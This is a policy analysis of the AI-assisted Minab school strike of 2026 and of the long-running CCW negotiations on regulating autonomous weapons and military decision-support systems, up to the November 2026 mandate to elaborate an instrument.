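On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites death tolls of 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

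The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the Iran school strike by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), but there is little doubt that the strike was American. An investigation began in March, and investigators questioned service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relied on CNN.

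The cause is much less certain. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors. It also reported that the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources and suggests targets, had recommended the school site. Erfan, who writes a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, covered this under a headline saying that the Pentagon "blames AI". That claim is too strong, because AI was one of several factors the officials named and the Pentagon had not published its findings as of late October.

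Retired general David Petraeus said that month he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Maven served as a decision support system and the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. But this would not answer the objection Bieri and Dickow raised in 2014, because if the software showed a military target based on old data, the person approving the strike may have seen nothing to contradict it. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer also saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the case.

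Outdated data can also lead to deadly mistakes without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The difference in Minab may be that people had less time to question the target. According to Erfan's account, the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours, and it had also cut the office responsible for protecting civilians. Human analysis was slow and expensive, but it would have given someone a chance to notice that the building was a school. If the account is accurate, the failure was largely one of integration, the problem Masuhr had wanted people to discuss.

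US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software is well suited to comparing a target list with recent images. It will prevent a mistake like this one only if it uses newer data than the system it is checking and someone has the time and authority to stop the strike.

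## Can autonomous weapons and military AI be limited by agreement?

In 2014, Bieri and Dickow thought states were unlikely to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons and more likely to agree on a code of conduct. There is still no treaty, but in November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to work out an "instrument" by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

### The case for a preventive ban

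The CCW is a framework to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. It had five protocols in 2014, including a ban on blinding lasers, and opponents of autonomous weapons wanted a sixth. At the first expert meeting, held in Geneva in May 2014, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan, the Vatican and civil society groups supported a ban.

They argued on legal grounds that nobody could ever program a machine to tell civilians from combatants and keep force proportionate, or hold a person responsible for what the machine did. They also thought it immoral to let a machine make the final decision on whether someone dies. They wanted to act early because armed forces are reluctant to give up a weapon they already use.

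The legal argument has lost some of its force because it rests partly on a prediction about software, which has become far better at recognising objects since 2014. Proportionality is harder to automate because it means weighing expected civilian deaths against a military advantage, and people disagree about how to do that. The moral argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, so better technology cannot refute it, but it will not persuade a government that rejects its premise.

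The International Committee of the Red Cross still argues for acting early, and in August 2026 it cited the laser protocol, which states agreed before the weapons had spread, as evidence that preventive regulation works (ICRC 2026). In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the American analysts Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre argued that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems relative to its military value. It also helps if the rule is clear, if states can check on each other and if few countries have to agree. The comparison with lasers is weak because autonomous weapons are hard to define and many armed forces expect a lot from them, whereas blinding lasers are horrible, easy to define and of limited use.

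Most states replied in 2014 that existing law was enough. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would violate international law. An autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants fails the check, so the state may not use it. These states wanted to enforce the existing law and feared that a new treaty that only some states joined would weaken it.

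Bieri and Dickow had doubts about this reply. Armed drones fall under the same law, but outsiders have found it hard to verify whether drone strikes comply with it, and much depends on the goodwill of the country that carries them out. Weapons reviews are similarly hard to verify because each state examines its own weapons and need not publish the result. Reviews also work best for finished products, but a software update can change how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets. In September 2026, the CCW states still could not agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review.

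### What counts as human control?

The experts who met in May 2014 broadly agreed that people should always have meaningful influence over lethal weapons, but they did not agree on what "meaningful" meant or how to define an autonomous system. A government could therefore support human control in principle without giving up any weapon it planned to build.

Germany said it wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons internationally. Dahlmann and Dickow argued in 2019 that it should first define human control, for example in a strategy document from the defence ministry. They hoped this would make military robotics "politically manageable".

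Autonomy comes in degrees, and some automatic weapons are old and uncontroversial. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a crew would be too slow. A ban based on technology would need an exception for them. A standard for human control could instead specify how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, and whether someone must be able to call it off. It could also cover decision support systems. But one country's definition of human control binds only its own armed forces, and each country will probably choose one that fits the weapons it already has.

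The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has worked on both questions. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating them in September 2025. The group's draft definition from that December, in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), is close to the one Dahlmann and Dickow used, but also requires that the weapon identify the target by itself. The definition applies even if a person sets the target's parameters or the weapon only destroys objects. For example, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks the first one it finds would count, even though an officer told it to look for radars, but a drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its operator probably would not.

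Human control is less settled. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording avoids the word "meaningful", but states can also disagree about what a context requires. In September, Russia accepted human control but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control, which would leave the requirement ruling out almost nothing.

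The definition also leaves out decision support systems, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not solve the problem of operators who see only what the software shows them.

### Why inspections are so difficult

The arms control treaties of the Cold War mostly limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and tanks. Autonomous systems are harder to inspect because the technology is dual-use. When Bieri and Dickow were writing, nobody had suggested banning unarmed systems, but they pointed out that it is technically easy to mount a weapon on one. An army could arm a warehouse full of delivery drones a week after inspectors had found them harmless. Soldiers in Ukraine have turned large numbers of commercial drones into weapons in this way.

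An army can also make a remotely controlled armed drone autonomous by installing new software. Inspectors would find this even harder to detect, because the aircraft looks the same afterwards. Even an inspector who reads the code cannot know which program the drone will run in a war.

Bieri and Dickow observed that the quality of weapons and the doctrine for using them increasingly mattered more than their number. They therefore called for arms control based on capabilities, but thought it would be extremely difficult to introduce because armed forces would have to reveal so much. For instance, to prove that a drone always waits for human approval, an army might have to show the drone's code, test results and mission records. A rival could use the same information to jam or deceive the drone, so even an army that keeps to the rules has a reason to refuse inspections.

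### Alternatives to a CCW protocol

Civil society groups had already suggested a treaty outside the CCW in case the talks there failed. Such a treaty would not need every state's consent. Like-minded states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Members can also leave, and by March 2026, as Al-Monitor noted, European states had withdrawn from the mine ban because of Russian threats. Bieri and Dickow's brief also mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and includes all three great powers. But those powers negotiated it themselves, so it is a poor model for a treaty written without them.

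Export controls can slow the spread of complete weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, covers armed drones. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not, and the United States never ratified it. Components are harder to control because most have civilian uses. Investigators have repeatedly found Western civilian electronics in Russian drones shot down over Ukraine, despite sanctions.

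Bieri and Dickow were slightly more hopeful about transparency. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur had complained that nobody knew who was developing and buying armed drones. They thought European states could exchange such data through the OSCE, a security organisation that includes Russia and the United States, but considered a worldwide exchange unlikely. A European exchange has also become less likely, because Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023.

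Bieri and Dickow thought a code of conduct had better chances. It could set rules for armed drones in domestic and irregular conflicts and for private military companies, and strengthen democratic control of the armed forces. In 2011, President Obama used armed drones in Libya without asking Congress, on the grounds that he expected no casualties. Bieri and Dickow saw this as a reason to extend parliamentary control explicitly to drones.

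Governments agree to norms more easily than to inspections because norms don't require them to admit foreign inspectors or give up a weapon. For the same reason, norms restrain governments less. The CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, and since 2023 governments have met at summits on responsible military AI. But the great powers have become less willing to sign even statements of principle. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the first summit, in The Hague. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the principles, and the United States and China did not.

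### The expert group's report

The CCW states held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, before handing the subject to the formal expert group. Their review conference of December 2021 made no progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked any move towards binding rules. In 2023 the group received a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a declaration.

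The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In August 2026, ICRC (2026) found that the draft captured much of the discussion and fulfilled the mandate, although a binding treaty would need several more elements. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but only after major cuts.

The Washington Post investigated these cuts and found, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarized the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The two countries also had the group delete requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. They made these changes behind closed doors on the last day. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller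 delegations could not keep up.

Xinhua is a state agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but statements by diplomats support the main points. In the UN's automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, with "important paragraphs deleted". Panama's delegate regretted the absence of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. Neither named the countries responsible. Human Rights Watch also noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

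At the same meeting, the delegates explained what they wanted to happen next.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, since more discussion would solve nothing |
| South Africa | Negotiations, but only within the CCW |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a legally binding instrument within the CCW |
| France | A new mandate, possibly for negotiations, that every state could accept |
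| China | Further development of rules under a mandate reached by consensus |
| India | More time for deliberation, and no stigma for new technologies |
| United States | Several years of detailed legal and technical work |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW, and no additional bans or restrictions |

The United States and India also proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the rules at home. This is close to the transparency that Bieri and Dickow thought achievable. It would help outsiders compare national policies, but governments can change those policies quickly. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. 谭 reported that several provisions of the existing directive, issued under President Biden in 2023, resembled those that diplomats had just deleted in Geneva. The government had not published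 a new version by late September.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted over 40 states in favour of negotiations at the start of the expert group's March session and over 70 at the end. Later in the year, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding and are easy to support. A better measure is the 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference.

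Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that the conference open negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block the proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how it was weakened. A clear majority initially backed talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were discussing whether to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and an hour and a half later they had been removed. The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

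Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. His account of the last night contains much more evidence against Russia than against the United States, although the headline blames both. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the outcome and reports that activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, was more positive, saying that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

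The word "elaborate" matters less than the campaigners suggest, because the CCW states have to agree unanimously and have not decided what kind of document they are writing. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted a binding treaty in 2024. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention and could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote.

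UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In March, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, already expected to miss this deadline.

In 2014 Bieri and Dickow thought a negotiating mandate unlikely and expected the talks to continue with experts from civil society. Their forecast has held for twelve years, though it was fairly safe for an organisation in which every member has a veto. The reason they gave, that most states saw no need for a protocol, is now out of date. By 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but a few military powers were blocking them.

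### Switzerland's position

Switzerland has become more ambitious as well. In 2014 it advocated applying and strengthening existing law, which suited its role as depositary of the Geneva Conventions, the state that keeps the official treaty documents. Bieri and Dickow suggested that Switzerland turn its experience with weapons reviews into "best practice guides" for other countries. Before the Swiss army buys a new weapon, experts from several federal departments check whether it could violate international law and, if necessary, define limits on its use.

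They also saw that dual-use technology would concern Switzerland directly. The army planned to buy unarmed Israeli Hermes 900 reconnaissance drones, which Swiss companies were reportedly helping to develop. A treaty on the use of autonomous weapons would hardly affect such work, but strict export controls on components might.

By September 2026 the Swiss government wanted a legally binding instrument, according to its delegate's statement in the United Nations transcript. It was open to combining binding rules with political commitments, opposed simply extending the old mandate, and regretted that the expert group had dropped elements Switzerland considered central. The November decision allows the combination Switzerland was open to, but it also allows a text with no binding rules. Because Switzerland wants the agreement inside the CCW, it needs the consent of both Russia and the United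 States.
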